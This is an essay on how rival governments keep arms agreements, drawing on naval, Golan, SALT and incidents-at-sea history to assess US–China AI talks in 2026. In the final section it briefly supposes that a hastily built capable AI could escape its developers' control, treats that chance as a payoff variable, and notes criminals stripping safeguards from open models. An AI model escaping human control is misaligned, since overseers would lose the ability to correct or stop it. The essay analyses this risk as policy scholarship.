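In Japan the officials best able to punish the government wanted it to leave its naval treaties. The Washington treaty of 1922 allowed Japan 60% as much battleship tonnage as the United States or Britain. Many Japanese naval officers insisted on 70%, because they believed a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 1.5 times the size of the defending one. At 60% the American fleet would be 1.67 times the size of Japan's, while at 70% it would be 1.43 times, just under what it needed.

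The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% because he thought Japan could not win a building race against a much richer country. Without a treaty, the ratio would have worsened. His chief naval adviser at the conference, Katō Kanji (no relation), was furious. Their supporters became known as the treaty faction and the fleet faction. Both were elite groups with expert knowledge and a strong interest in the agreement, so elite accountability could have led the government either to keep the treaty or to abandon it.

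At first the treaty faction prevailed, partly because Katō Tomosaburō had the authority to overrule everyone else. He became prime minister in 1922 and died the following year. In 1930 the government of Hamaguchi Osachi signed a second treaty, in London, that extended the limits to cruisers and submarines. Katō Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, objected that the civilians had infringed on the emperor's command of the armed forces, and he resigned in protest. That November a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who never fully recovered and died in 1931.

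The fleet faction then took over the navy. A sympathetic imperial prince became chief of the Naval General Staff in 1932, and over the next two years the navy minister forced leading supporters of the treaties into retirement. In May 1932 young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. After that, politicians who wanted to keep the limits risked their lives as well as their careers. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and was free of its limits two years later.

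Japan's government was only partly closed. The country had elections and a lively press, and Hamaguchi had won a large majority a few months before the London treaty. But voters could not protect the agreement against officers who could bring down a cabinet. Japan's situation had also changed, since it had seized Manchuria in 1931 and expected trouble with the United States. The naval purge still mattered, because it removed the officers who would have argued, correctly, that Japan could not win a shipbuilding race.

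For an agreement to last, the people who can remove the leader must prefer the agreement to what would follow it. Soviet ministers generally did in the 1970s, and Japanese admirals did until about 1932.

### New leaders and new agreements

Japan's experience suggests that political upheaval is dangerous for arms control. Vaynman thinks it can also lead to agreements, because it makes foreign governments less sure of their old beliefs about a rival. She calls the response hedging when the two states used to trust each other, and risking when they didn't. A new leader can have this effect without being a reformer or even looking like one.

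The same doubt can produce different agreements. Suppose, for example, that a government chooses among four arrangements, and its payoff depends on whether the rival is honest. Monitoring is expensive, but it limits the damage when the rival cheats.

| Arrangement | Payoff if the rival is honest | Payoff if the rival cheats | Best choice when the chance of cheating is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal restraint | 4 | −12 | Below 8% |
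| Written agreement with exchanges of reports | 3.5 | −6.5 | 8% to 21% |
| Written agreement with intrusive inspection | 2 | −1 | 21% to 67% |
| No restraint | 0 | 0 | Above 67% |

A government that thinks a rival has a 5% chance of cheating sees no need for a written agreement. If turmoil in the rival country raises that estimate to 15%, the government hedges by asking for an agreement that requires regular reports. A government that starts with an estimate of 90% wants no agreement. If turmoil lowers its estimate to 50%, it will risk one, but only with inspectors, because it still thinks the rival is as likely as not to cheat.

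Vaynman tested this in her 2014 dissertation, an earlier version of the work, using a data set of agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Changes of leadership and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after adjusting for other causes. The kind of monitoring that followed a period of upheaval also depended on the two states' earlier relations, as the theory predicts. The book's case studies include the Egyptian–Israeli peace of 1979, the Lahore Declaration by India and Pakistan in 1999 and the Iran nuclear deal.

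The finding is about when governments sign agreements, so it isn't evidence of whether they comply. It is also hard to be sure that upheaval causes them to sign. An economic crisis might bring down a leader and, separately, make the country too poor for an arms race. And if a new leader makes foreigners less certain of their old beliefs, that should also affect agreements already in force, because a government that has relied on its rival's good behaviour may decide it no longer can.

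### The Golan limits after Assad

Israel did this in December 2024. Its 1974 agreement with Syria limited the forces on either side of the Golan buffer zone. Within ten kilometres of the zone, each country could keep up to 6,000 soldiers, 75 tanks and 36 short-range guns. In the next ten kilometres, each could have up to 450 tanks. Anti-aircraft missiles had to stay at least 25 kilometres from the zone.

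The Golan front stayed mostly quiet from Syria's 1974 disengagement agreement with Israel until Hafez al-Assad's death in 2000, although nobody in Damascus could have punished him for moving his tanks forward. He controlled the party, the security services and senior appointments. His son Bashar succeeded him and kept to the agreement until civil war brought fighting into the buffer zone. The obvious explanation is the Israeli army, which was stronger than Syria's and only about 60 kilometres from Damascus. UN observers also reported on both sides' deployments, so the Assads could not expect a build-up to go unnoticed.

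When rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, Syrian soldiers abandoned their posts. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, declared that the 1974 disengagement agreement with Syria had collapsed, and Israeli troops moved into the buffer zone. Under international law, a change of government in one state does not generally free the other from an agreement, and the UN maintained that this one was still in force. Syria's new leaders had not renounced it.

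Israel had reason to worry, since it did not know who would control the abandoned positions. But Israel, a democracy, dropped a limit that Syria's dictatorship had largely observed for decades, and Netanyahu suffered no obvious loss of support among Israeli voters for it. The collapse of the Syrian army also removed the main deterrent to dropping the limit, because Syria could no longer retaliate.

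### Three American withdrawals

The United States has left three major arms agreements since 2001. If voters made promises stronger, its record should be better than this.

| Agreement | In operation | President who made it | President who left it | Whether the other side was complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Nixon | George W. Bush | Yes, after the Soviet Union gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar |
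| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | Obama | Trump | Yes, according to international inspectors |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Reagan | Trump | No, according to the United States and its NATO allies |

The ABM Treaty prohibited the defences Bush wanted to build against missiles from countries such as North Korea. He gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001 and did not ask Congress to vote. Thirty-two members of the House sued him, and a federal judge dismissed the case. The Senate can demand major concessions from a president before it approves a treaty, but it had no say in Bush's withdrawal from this one. Bush won re-election in 2004 after a campaign in which the treaty hardly came up.

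Trump's withdrawal from the Iran deal is stronger evidence against the democratic advantage, because many voters had heard of the agreement. A CNN poll in May 2018 found that 63% of Americans opposed leaving. But Trump had promised during his 2016 campaign to dismantle the deal, so he risked audience costs among his own supporters if he kept his predecessor's promise.

The legal form of the agreements made only a limited difference, since presidents left all three. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* calls the United States "an international anomaly" because a president can bind the country through either a treaty or an executive agreement. The Iran deal was neither, which made it easy to abandon. The other two were treaties that the Senate had approved by large majorities, and presidents left them only after about thirty years.

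The INF case is different because Russia had already built a forbidden missile. The United States withdrew openly and gave its reasons, while Russia denied the breach. A partner can at least prepare for an open withdrawal, but it loses the agreement either way.

Three withdrawals are too few to show that democracies keep agreements for less time than closed governments. The United States was also far stronger than Russia in 2002 and than Iran in 2018, so it had less to fear from leaving than the Soviet Union would have had in the 1970s. The cases do show that elections do little to protect an agreement when voters don't care about it, or when the president's supporters want it gone.

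Foreign governments can take elections into account when they negotiate. *Re-election and Renegotiation* models bargaining with a government that may soon lose office, where any agreement made before the election becomes the basis for later renegotiation. It finds that a possible change of government can make a deal more likely or cause the talks to fail, depending partly on how far the governments and voters disagree.

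A new president can also rescue an agreement. New START was about to expire when Joe Biden took office in January 2021. A week later he telephoned Putin, and the two governments extended the treaty by the full five years its terms allowed, as Kitfield recounts. Russia suspended the treaty two years later without any change of leader, and both houses of its parliament approved the suspension the day after Putin announced it.

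## Settling disputes in private

Fear of voters or colleagues may make a leader keep a promise, but governments also argue about whether anyone has broken one. A satellite photograph can show something that might be a forbidden weapon or harmless. If the government that took the photograph publishes it, the accused government must defend itself in front of allies and rivals, and stopping the activity would look like a confession. A standing private channel makes it easier to stop. Experts from both sides meet regularly, one side describes what it has seen, and the other either explains it or quietly changes what it is doing.

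In a private dispute, the other party to the agreement knows about the suspicious activity and only outsiders don't. A government that hides a breach, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme, is hiding it from the other party too.

Suppose a government gains V by continuing a doubtful activity, expects the other side's response to cost it R, and would lose F in prestige by stopping. It will stop if

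R > V + F

If V is 1 and R is 3, the accused government stops after a private complaint, when F is close to 0. If a public accusation raises F to 4, it carries on unless publicity also raises R above 5. Publicity can raise R because a government will find it harder to drop a dispute after accusing a rival in public. If V is 10, a private complaint backed by an R of 3 won't work. Private channels should therefore work best for disputes over things that neither side values much.

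### The Standing Consultative Commission

The ABM Treaty of 1972 created the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with doubts about compliance, and the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles used it too. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year from 1973. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it liked. The first American commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, had spent 14 years at the CIA working on foreign missiles and space activities. His Soviet counterpart was General G. I. Ustinov (not the defence minister), whose deputy was a diplomat.

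The Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission Regulations* reprints the commission's rules, which run to nine short paragraphs. The eighth requires the commission to meet in private and bars it from publishing its proceedings without the "express consent of both Commissioners".

Graybeal and his successor, Robert Buchheim, described the commission's work to senators at a secret hearing in September 1979. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published the record that November as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), together with a State Department report on each dispute. Graybeal said the negotiators had made clear that the privacy rule gave neither commissioner a veto over his government, so the United States could still publish the proceedings if it decided that was in its interest.

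The commission spent most of its time on practical matters, such as how to scrap a missile launcher so thoroughly that restoring it would take longer than building a new one. Complaints took up little of its time, and the Soviets insisted on raising about as many as the Americans did. One Soviet complaint concerned 177 obsolete American launchers, some of which the government had sold. Graybeal thought the Soviets had raised it partly to match the number of American complaints.

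### Three complaints

In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that the radar of a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, the SA-5, was tracking ballistic missiles as they came down at a test range. The ABM Treaty banned testing air defence radars against ballistic missiles, because a country could otherwise turn its air defences into a missile defence. The Soviet delegates denied running such tests and said the treaty allowed air defence radars to be used for safety and measurement at test ranges, as the Americans had said in a statement of their own in 1972. A short time later the tracking stopped, as the Americans had wanted. The Soviet Union had admitted nothing, and it may simply have finished its tests.

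The second dispute was about old launchers, which the Soviet Union had to dismantle within four months of sending replacement missiles to sea on new submarines. In early 1976 it was late in dismantling 41 of them. Before the Americans could complain, the Soviet delegates admitted this and promised to finish by 1 June. They also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement missiles begin sea trials until then.

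According to the State Department report, the Soviet Union met both conditions. But the columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, wrote that the work dragged on until October. Graybeal told the senators only that the Soviets "did eventually get back on schedule". He considered the delay the one clear violation he knew of, though it broke the commission's procedures rather than the limit on working launchers. Senator Edmund Muskie doubted that the distinction mattered much, since the procedures existed to protect the limit.

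In the third case the United States changed its behaviour. From 1973 it covered some of its Minuteman missile silos with prefabricated shelters of about 250 square metres while crews strengthened the silos. The Soviets complained that the shelters hid the silos from satellites. The Americans replied that the shelters were only there to keep out the weather, but in 1977 they made them almost 50% smaller. When the Soviets said they still couldn't see the silos properly, the Americans refused to do more, but then gave up the shelters in May 1979 as the two sides were finishing SALT II.

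The commission failed to settle an argument over the SS-19, a Soviet missile much larger than the one it replaced. The United States had declared in 1972 that it would treat any missile of that size as "heavy", which would have made it illegal in the older missile's silos, but the Soviet negotiators had rejected this definition. The commission, which could clarify an agreed limit but couldn't easily supply a missing one, passed the problem to the SALT II negotiators.

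Graybeal and Buchheim were praising their own work, and the Carter administration wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, so their account is probably a little too favorable. Still, it helps explain why a private complaint could influence a government that did not have to fear voters. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official at the hearing, judged that the Soviet delegates could not have admitted to being late without permission from the highest leadership, so complaints evidently reached the people who could order a change. Buchheim added that Soviet officials would tolerate the word "cheating" in a private meeting but disliked hearing it "out in the street".

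### When the accusations became public

The commission's work was never completely private. American newspapers and magazines discussed supposed Soviet violations before a special session in early 1975, and the Soviets complained. In 1978 the Carter administration published a report on compliance, partly to calm senators after Melvin Laird, a former defense secretary, had written in *Reader's Digest* that the Russians were cheating. The report drew largely on the commission's proceedings, according to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press article from the time. Moscow objected in March 1978 and then let the matter drop. The Americans gave up their shelters more than a year later, so publishing the results of earlier disputes apparently did little harm.

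President Reagan's administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of violations while the disputes were still going on. In 1983 the journalist Peter Pringle, in *Reagan's accusations could destroy S.A.L.T. Treaty*, wrote that it was abandoning a decade of secret and "extraordinarily successful" dispute settlement. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, argues that the administration played down the commission throughout its first term, and that allegations of cheating in the press made useful discussion harder still. By early 1987 Congress had received four reports on Soviet violations. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which Reagan signed that year, describes briefings on the subject as a way of "maintaining pressure on the Soviet Union". At first Moscow showed no sign of yielding. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*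 reported that the Soviet news agency Tass had called one round of charges an "anti-Soviet song and dance".

But the commission's troubles began before most of the public charges. A file list at the Reagan Library includes memos to the president from Secretary of State Alexander Haig and from Richard Allen about postponing one of its sessions. Allen was national security adviser only in Reagan's first year. Everard also notes that many directors of the Committee on the Present Danger, which had campaigned against SALT II, took jobs in the new administration. They had little reason to use a commission that existed partly to keep such agreements working.

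The disputes had also become harder to settle. In 1977 the Soviet Union removed a large net that was hiding a test silo, while still denying that the agreement applied to it. Removing the net cost almost nothing, but abandoning the Krasnoyarsk radar would have been expensive. Soviet delegates gave their cover story for the radar in private, months before the United States published its first list of violations.

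Worse relations and a more serious breach therefore probably damaged the commission more than publicity did. Publicity may still have made it harder for the Soviet government to back down over the radar, since its officials admitted the breach to one another in 1986 but did not admit it publicly until 1989. Reagan was also not free to keep quiet. According to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, the report of January 1984 was largely a response to pressure from three conservative senators and their allies, and Reagan told Congress in a message that it had asked him for a report (Reagan Library, 1984).

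The commission continued to work, to a limited extent. *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* (Graybeal and Krepon, 1988) cites an August 1985 article titled "Agreement Breathes New Life into SCC". In July 1986 the commission held a special session at Soviet request, after Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the SALT limits. The Americans proposed a looser arrangement of mutual restraint, which the Soviets rejected.

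### Incidents at sea

The Soviet navy grew quickly in the 1960s, and its ships and aircraft began to meet American ones more often. After several collisions and unsafe flights, the United States proposed talks in 1968, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required captains to stay far enough apart to avoid collisions, and banned them from aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships or shining searchlights at their bridges. Each side had to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of any planned action that could endanger ships or aircraft. According to the FAS account, a 1973 protocol also banned simulated attacks on the other side's nonmilitary ships. If a captain broke the rules, the other navy complained through the attachés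 in the two capitals, and admirals reviewed the incidents each year.

The May 1980 review was a hard test. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan in December, and in April the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of harassing the USS Harlan County, which was monitoring a naval exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, counts eight alleged violations in just over two weeks. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, argued that a delay would let the Soviets claim the agreement had been breached and needed renegotiating, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment. This offended their hosts, who repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

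Later reviews were businesslike and frugal. The Soviet visitors toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia.

The evidence that the agreement reduced dangerous encounters comes mainly from people who took part. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Lehman had little reason to flatter the Soviet Union, but he gave examples rather than yearly counts of incidents. Without such counts, it is hard to separate the agreement's effects from those of changes in where the fleets sailed and how often they met.

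Dangerous encounters continued. In 2016, American officers used the annual meeting to object to close passes by Russian ships and aircraft, according to Stars and Stripes (2016).

Smith and Winkler both see advantages in low visibility. Smith's encyclopedia entry credits the quick negotiations partly to their staying out of politics, and Winkler thinks the lack of a fiftieth anniversary celebration in 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, may have been a good thing. The events of 1980 give this view some support. President Carter publicly punished Moscow over Afghanistan and asked the Senate to put SALT II aside, while the naval review went ahead, though with fewer dinners. The comparison is imperfect, because SALT II was already in trouble in the Senate and Cifrino's argument would have made sense even if the review had been well known.

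The agreement was also easy to keep, because it limited no weapons and neither navy wanted to lose a ship in an accident. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, which opposes a similar deal with China, stresses that the Soviet navy operated all over the world, so the two fleets kept meeting. Eleven other NATO members made the same kind of agreement with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The format still appeals to governments. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Lonergan (2026) describes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*.

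### What a quiet channel can hide

Critics of the commission worried that a government that had worked hard for a treaty would prefer not to find violations. Senator John Glenn told Graybeal that the Carter administration was spending millions of dollars to promote SALT II, and that no president would be keen to report a major breach soon afterwards. Graybeal answered that anyone who believed in the treaty would want to raise doubts early, before they destroyed confidence in it.

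That advice is good, but it doesn't remove the temptation Glenn described. The United States did not raise the SS-19 in the commission until early 1975, nearly two years after the missile's first test. Officials said they had needed time to measure the missile and had disagreed about how to proceed.

The argument for privacy is weaker in the case of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1990 the American and British governments took their evidence to Moscow quietly, partly because they didn't want to weaken Gorbachev. Soviet officials denied everything. Private diplomacy gave the people running the programme more time, and the programme outlasted the Soviet Union. A public accusation might have forced Gorbachev to confront his generals sooner, or it might have helped his opponents.

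Six congressional committees received a record of every understanding the commission reached, but Congress objected that they did not see the minutes of the group of American officials who discussed which suspicions to raise. It was easier for them to learn how a complaint had ended than why the government had dropped one. Muskie thought the public fared worse, since people tend to believe a specific charge that gets no specific answer. Buchheim had opened the hearing by defending the privacy rule. He argued that governments customarily negotiate in private and that the commission was in effect a permanent negotiation.

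Graybeal suggested keeping discussions private while they lasted and then considering whether to publish the results. This is probably the best compromise, and the Carter administration's 1978 report suggests that Moscow could accept it. It wouldn't have satisfied Glenn, who worried about complaints the government never made.

Graybeal also defended secrecy as a way to protect intelligence sources, and said that Soviet uncertainty about American satellites and sensors was one of the best deterrents to cheating. But the accused government learns what the other side has seen even when a complaint is made in private. His argument therefore supports being careful about what to reveal in any forum more than it supports keeping the discussions from Congress.

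US allies had no seat on the commission, although a Soviet missile defence would have mattered to them too. In October 1985 the US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, showed NATO ministers photographs and charts of alleged violations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Uses Photos, Charts to Tell NATO That Soviets Violate Arms Pacts*, several said afterwards that the evidence was convincing, but the ministers broadly agreed that this made verifiable arms control more important.

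## Whether the United States and China have an AI bargain worth keeping

Governments under little public pressure mostly kept arms agreements when both sides wanted the limit, each could detect the other's violations in time, monitoring did not expose too much, and powerful people at home preferred the agreement to what would follow if it ended. If the United States and China can meet all four conditions for frontier AI, an agreement between them could hold without public pressure. A shared interest in the limit comes first, because there is no need to detect breaches of a limit that neither side wants.

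Two governments can fear the same danger without sharing an interest. Both might worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, while each still wants to build the strongest model first.

### What the two governments have agreed since 2023

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their governments held only one session, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three analysts at Fudan University's AI governance centre. The Americans sent technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted Washington to lift its export controls on advanced AI chips, as Singer (2026) recounts in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*.

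On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had until then resisted saying so in public, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The American government had adopted a similar rule for itself a month before the Lima meeting.

The talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. They revived because of Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026 but declined to release publicly. Mythos had found previously unknown security holes in software. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls Mythos the turning point. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful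 models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

Bessent made a more specific proposal on 20 September, when he met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

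Xi made a state visit to the United States a few days later, and the two governments published separate lists of results. Both lists include a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology and a channel for incidents. The American list calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, but *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses "AI" throughout.

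Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The table shows how little each outcome requires.

| Date | Outcome | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Statement on nuclear weapons | Keeping humans in control of the decision to use them; no means of checking |
| May 2026 | Agreement to start a dialogue on AI | Meeting |
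| September 2026 | Regular AI or "super intelligence" dialogue | Another exchange of views in November |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Setting it up; no published list of what to report |
| September 2026 | Planned memorandum between the two militaries | Agreeing "as soon as possible" on crisis communication, which need not involve AI |
| November 2026 | Understanding on humans in military decisions | Unclear; Bessent announced it, and China's report of the meeting does not mention it |

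AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the last of these in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi wanted AI to remain "under human control" and asked for more coordination on safety. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

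The incident channel is similarly vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said how serious an incident must be for the two sides to use it. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the dialogue session planned for that month took place.

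Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI, change the balance between the two countries or provide for verification and enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and so less likely to fight by accident. Schelling and Halperin define arms control more broadly, and their definition would include a channel that made war less likely. But Lonergan is right that the dialogue and the channel don't restrain either country's AI. Neither government has yet given up anything it wanted, so none of these outcomes shows that they share an interest in limiting frontier AI.

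Even the statement on nuclear weapons, the firmest of the six, is weak evidence. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. Each had its own reasons to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons, and the two governments negotiated only when and where to say so. The statement is shallow in the sense that Downs and colleagues use for treaties, so both sides will find it easy to keep.

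The next meeting should be at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026), published on 5 December. The main unfinished business from Shenzhen is tariffs.

### If one side expects to win for good

A government that expects a permanent lead in AI may think it can break a limit without facing a response from the other side. A capable enough AI could do much of the work of designing its successor, so a country a few months ahead might improve its models faster than its rival and never lose the lead. It might then use those models to disable the rival's computer networks or to design weapons the rival couldn't match. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

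The repeated game shows how confident a government would have to be. Take the same payoffs as before (3 a year for mutual restraint, 5 for building alone, 1 for a race) and a discount factor of 0.9, so that restraint for ever is worth 30. A government that breaks the limit, and whose rival responds after a year, gets 5 and then a race, which comes to 14. But if it gains a permanent lead in that year, it gets 5 every year, which comes to 50. If p is the chance of gaining such a lead, breaking the limit is worth

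50p + 14(1 − p)

This is more than 30 when p is above about 0.44, so an even chance of winning would be enough for a government, even though the rival in this example notices the breach after only a year.

There are reasons to doubt that p is so high. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1945 and lost it four years later. An AI lead may be lost even faster, because developers can train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. The White House alleged in 2026 that groups based mainly in China were doing this to American models on an "industrial" scale. On the other hand, AI can help to design better AI, while nuclear weapons could not help to design better weapons, so the 1940s may be a poor guide. The objection also depends on what leaders believe, since a government that wrongly expects a permanent lead will break a limit just as readily as one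 that is right.

### Dangers that both might share

The best reply to this objection is that winning may be dangerous for the winner. Developers can't yet reliably ensure that a very capable AI will do what they intend, and one built in a hurry might escape their control. Suppose there is a chance r of this, and that a government would consider it as bad as a permanent lead is good, a payoff of −50. Even a government certain to win the race would then expect only

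50(1 − r) − 50r

This falls below 30 when r is above 0.2, so with these numbers, a leader who saw a one-in-four chance of losing control would prefer mutual restraint to certain victory.

A danger of that size would leave a different problem. Suppose it cuts the payoff for building alone from 5 to 2. Neither government now wants to build while the other holds back, but each would still rather build than be the only one holding back, which pays 0. If s is the chance that the other side will hold back, restraint pays when

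3s ≥ 2s + (1 − s)

so s must be at least a half. Each government has to believe that the other one sees the danger too. Talks that merely exchange information could help with this, and it is the strongest argument for the kind of dialogue that began in 2026.

A leader who thought r was close to 1 would have little reason to race. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take roughly this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they want an internationally enforced halt. If they are right, the permanent-lead objection fails because nobody would survive to enjoy the lead, and a halt would suit both governments far better than a race. But a government keeps an agreement because of what it believes, and neither Washington nor Beijing behaves as if it believed that superintelligence would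 kill everyone.

Some Chinese officials and researchers appear to take the risk seriously. Xi called for human control of AI in September and November. Lonergan says China regards AI as a possible threat to the security of the Communist Party as well as to international security, and a ruling party has obvious reasons to dislike a technology it can't control. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites tests for extreme risks by Shanghai AI Lab. An Anthropic co-founder called the results similar to his own company's, which suggests that experts in the two countries agree about some of the dangers. The evidence that Xi would accept a limit on Chinese models is much weaker, since he can call for human control without giving anything up.

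The American position is less encouraging. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation. He may be worried about losing control of AI, but so far he has been more worried about falling behind China.

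Both governments more clearly share a fear of misuse by others. Neither wants criminals to use AI to attack its banks, or terrorists to use it to make biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar interest in the 1960s, when they negotiated a treaty to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons while continuing to build their own. An AI agreement could be just as easy for both governments to accept, because they could agree on how to protect models from thieves, or on which abilities to test for before release, and still build AI as fast as they liked.

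Open models complicate even this narrower bargain. Washington wants to keep powerful models from non-state actors, but most leading Chinese models are open, meaning that anyone can download, modify and run them. A criminal can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model. China relies on open models to spread its technology at home and abroad, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect it to see any pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its industry. They therefore want the talks to cover ways of making open models safer, though they call this an unsolved technical problem. The United States encourages open models too, but Bessent has complained that "dangerous" Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks.

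### Whether the two sides have to be level

Rough parity evidently helps rivals agree to limit their weapons, but the weaker side can accept less if it expects to fall further behind without a deal. The Soviet Union refused a missile freeze in 1964, when it was far behind, while Japan accepted a smaller fleet than America's in 1922. The stronger side must also have some reason to stop before its lead grows.

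The size of the American lead over China in AI depends on the measure. The analysts at Fudan University cite Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers people prefer, so it could miss a larger gap on the hardest tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind". But American private investment in AI is about 23 times China's, and Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips.

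A small gap in models and a large one in chips could lead both governments to expect to gain from a race. The Americans can hope that chips will widen their lead, and the Chinese can hope to close a gap of months soon. Each side's public explanation of the talks reflects this confidence. Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Some of this is surely posturing. But if each government privately gives itself a 60% chance of winning, at least one of them is wrong, and both may still turn down a deal that treats them as equals. An agreement might become more likely if both governments shared an accurate estimate of the gap than if the gap closed.

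China would prefer a common ceiling on training compute to a freeze on the abilities of existing models. A freeze would keep China behind, whereas a ceiling set above what either country now uses would give it time to catch up and stop the United States from pulling away. American leaders would agree to such a ceiling only if they feared the models that could be trained above it more than they valued their lead.

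### Whether to negotiate limits

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, objects to a limit for this reason. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, published a week before the Beijing summit, argues that if the United States restrains its companies, others will use the time to catch up with or overtake them. It recommends talking to China about shared concerns and crisis communication without signing an agreement. As historical warnings, it cites the Washington Naval Treaty, which Japan left, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

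The naval example is weaker than R Street suggests, because Japan's departure also ended the limits on total tonnage for its rivals, and the United States then easily outbuilt Japan. The biological weapons example is better, although the United States gave up little by signing the Convention. R Street's argument is stronger for frontier AI, which the United States wants very much. It is strongest if AI developers could cheat unseen, as Soviet biologists did, so the case for a binding limit depends heavily on verification.

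MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, also oppose an arms control negotiation, though they expect more from the talks than R Street does. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce particular risks. Neither side would make its precautions conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel," a term they take from Matt Sheehan, another Carnegie researcher. Limits on release might come later, once the two countries have restored some trust.

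Parallel precautions should last, because each government would take them whatever the other did. For the same reason, they can't stop a race, in which each government would hold back only if the other did. The superpowers signed SALT I while they were still hostile, which suggests that governments don't have to trust each other before they reach an agreement. But even a meeting of experts, which takes little effort, can fail if the two delegations want to discuss different subjects, as happened in Geneva.

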